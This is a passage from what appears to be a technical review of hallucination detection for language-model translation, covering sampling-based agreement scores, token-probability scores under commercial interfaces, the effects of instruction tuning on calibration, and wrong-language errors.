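Trained classifiers and prompted judges both reached the top places. The winning model-agnostic entry partly used SelfCheckGPT, but it combined so many other methods that its rank is weak evidence for using agreement between samples. The two simpler SelfCheckGPT entries finished well behind, and neither seems to have compared alternative translations. Team CentreBack calculated contradiction scores and set a threshold on labelled examples. NU-RU prompted GPT-3.5 for the same judgement five times and took the majority, which measures the consistency of the judge rather than the translation model.

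None of the 33 entries that Mickus and colleagues summarise is listed as using the token probabilities of the model that wrote the output. Few teams examined those models at all, and the best accuracy was lower in the model-aware track than in the model-agnostic one. These results reflect what the teams chose to try. They had little reason to study the model's uncertainty because they could consult a correct reference, which also makes many of the entries "oracles" in the sense of Dale and colleagues.

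### Detection through a commercial interface

A company that runs its own translation model can compute every score in both families, but a customer of a commercial language model often can't compute them all. If the interface returns only the probability of each chosen token, the customer can compute Seq-Logprob but not token entropy, which needs the whole distribution. If the interface returns only text, the customer can compute neither.

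*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that token entropy then has to be estimated from several sampled outputs, by counting how often each next token appears. This is feasible for the first word of a translation but quickly becomes impractical for later words. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.4 as the first word and "staff" a probability of 0.5 after it. Of ten samples, about four would begin with "The" and two with "The staff", so only two would help estimate the distribution of the next word. Sampling also tends to miss rare tokens, since a token with a probability of 0.02 has only an 18% chance of appearing in ten draws from the same position.

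When a model's probabilities are hidden, agreement scores have an advantage because comparing whole outputs makes better use of the samples. However, hidden probabilities also limit which agreement scores can be computed. Only the discrete version of semantic entropy can be computed from text alone, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it is of little use for long sentences. Average similarity, measured by shared words or embeddings, is probably a better choice for translation.

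Sampling may detect hallucinations less well than methods that use the model's internal states. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* compared three detectors for question answering, using four open models and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better than two sampling-based methods, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, including in the low-resource languages. Detection performance also declined much less than answer accuracy in those languages. But the classifiers needed labelled examples in the language concerned, and did poorly if trained only on English.

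Users usually cannot run MC dropout through a commercial interface, and Sarti and colleagues could not use it on the open model Aya 23 either. Users can replace the dropout translations in MC-DSim with random samples, but the result on LfaN-Hall is then only indirect evidence of how well the modified score will work.

### Confidence after instruction tuning

After most language models learn to predict text, developers train them further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This can change what their probabilities mean. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

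Training makes Seq-Logprob less reliable if it raises the probability of errors more than that of correct translations, though a uniform rise in confidence would do no harm. Agreement scores are affected too, because a model with more extreme probabilities produces less varied samples. The LM-Polygraph results for translation don't establish how serious these problems are, because the benchmark used versions of the models without instruction tuning.

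Training models to express uncertainty may make the remaining errors harder to detect. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations in question answering, and found that the detectors flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. They argue that as models abstain more, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, where the output gives output-based scores the least evidence of a mistake. A test of translation detectors that counts refusals as hallucinations could hide the same weakness if the detectors caught the refusals but missed the fabricated content.

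When a model translates into the wrong language, it probably does so with high confidence. Malinin and Gales found that conventional models copied French input with more confidence than they translated English. In HalloMTBench, all four language models made similar substitutions, often producing Spanish instead of Portuguese and Chinese instead of Japanese. Wu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes such mixing worse. In their main comparison, DeepSeek-V3 had trouble with Arabic and DeepSeek-R1 failed heavily on Vietnamese, which shows more clearly that the errors changed than that they increased.

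If a model writes Spanish in all ten samples when the user wanted Portuguese, every agreement score will be high. Cross-lingual embeddings won't help, because the Spanish has the right meaning. A language identifier would catch the error without using the model's uncertainty.
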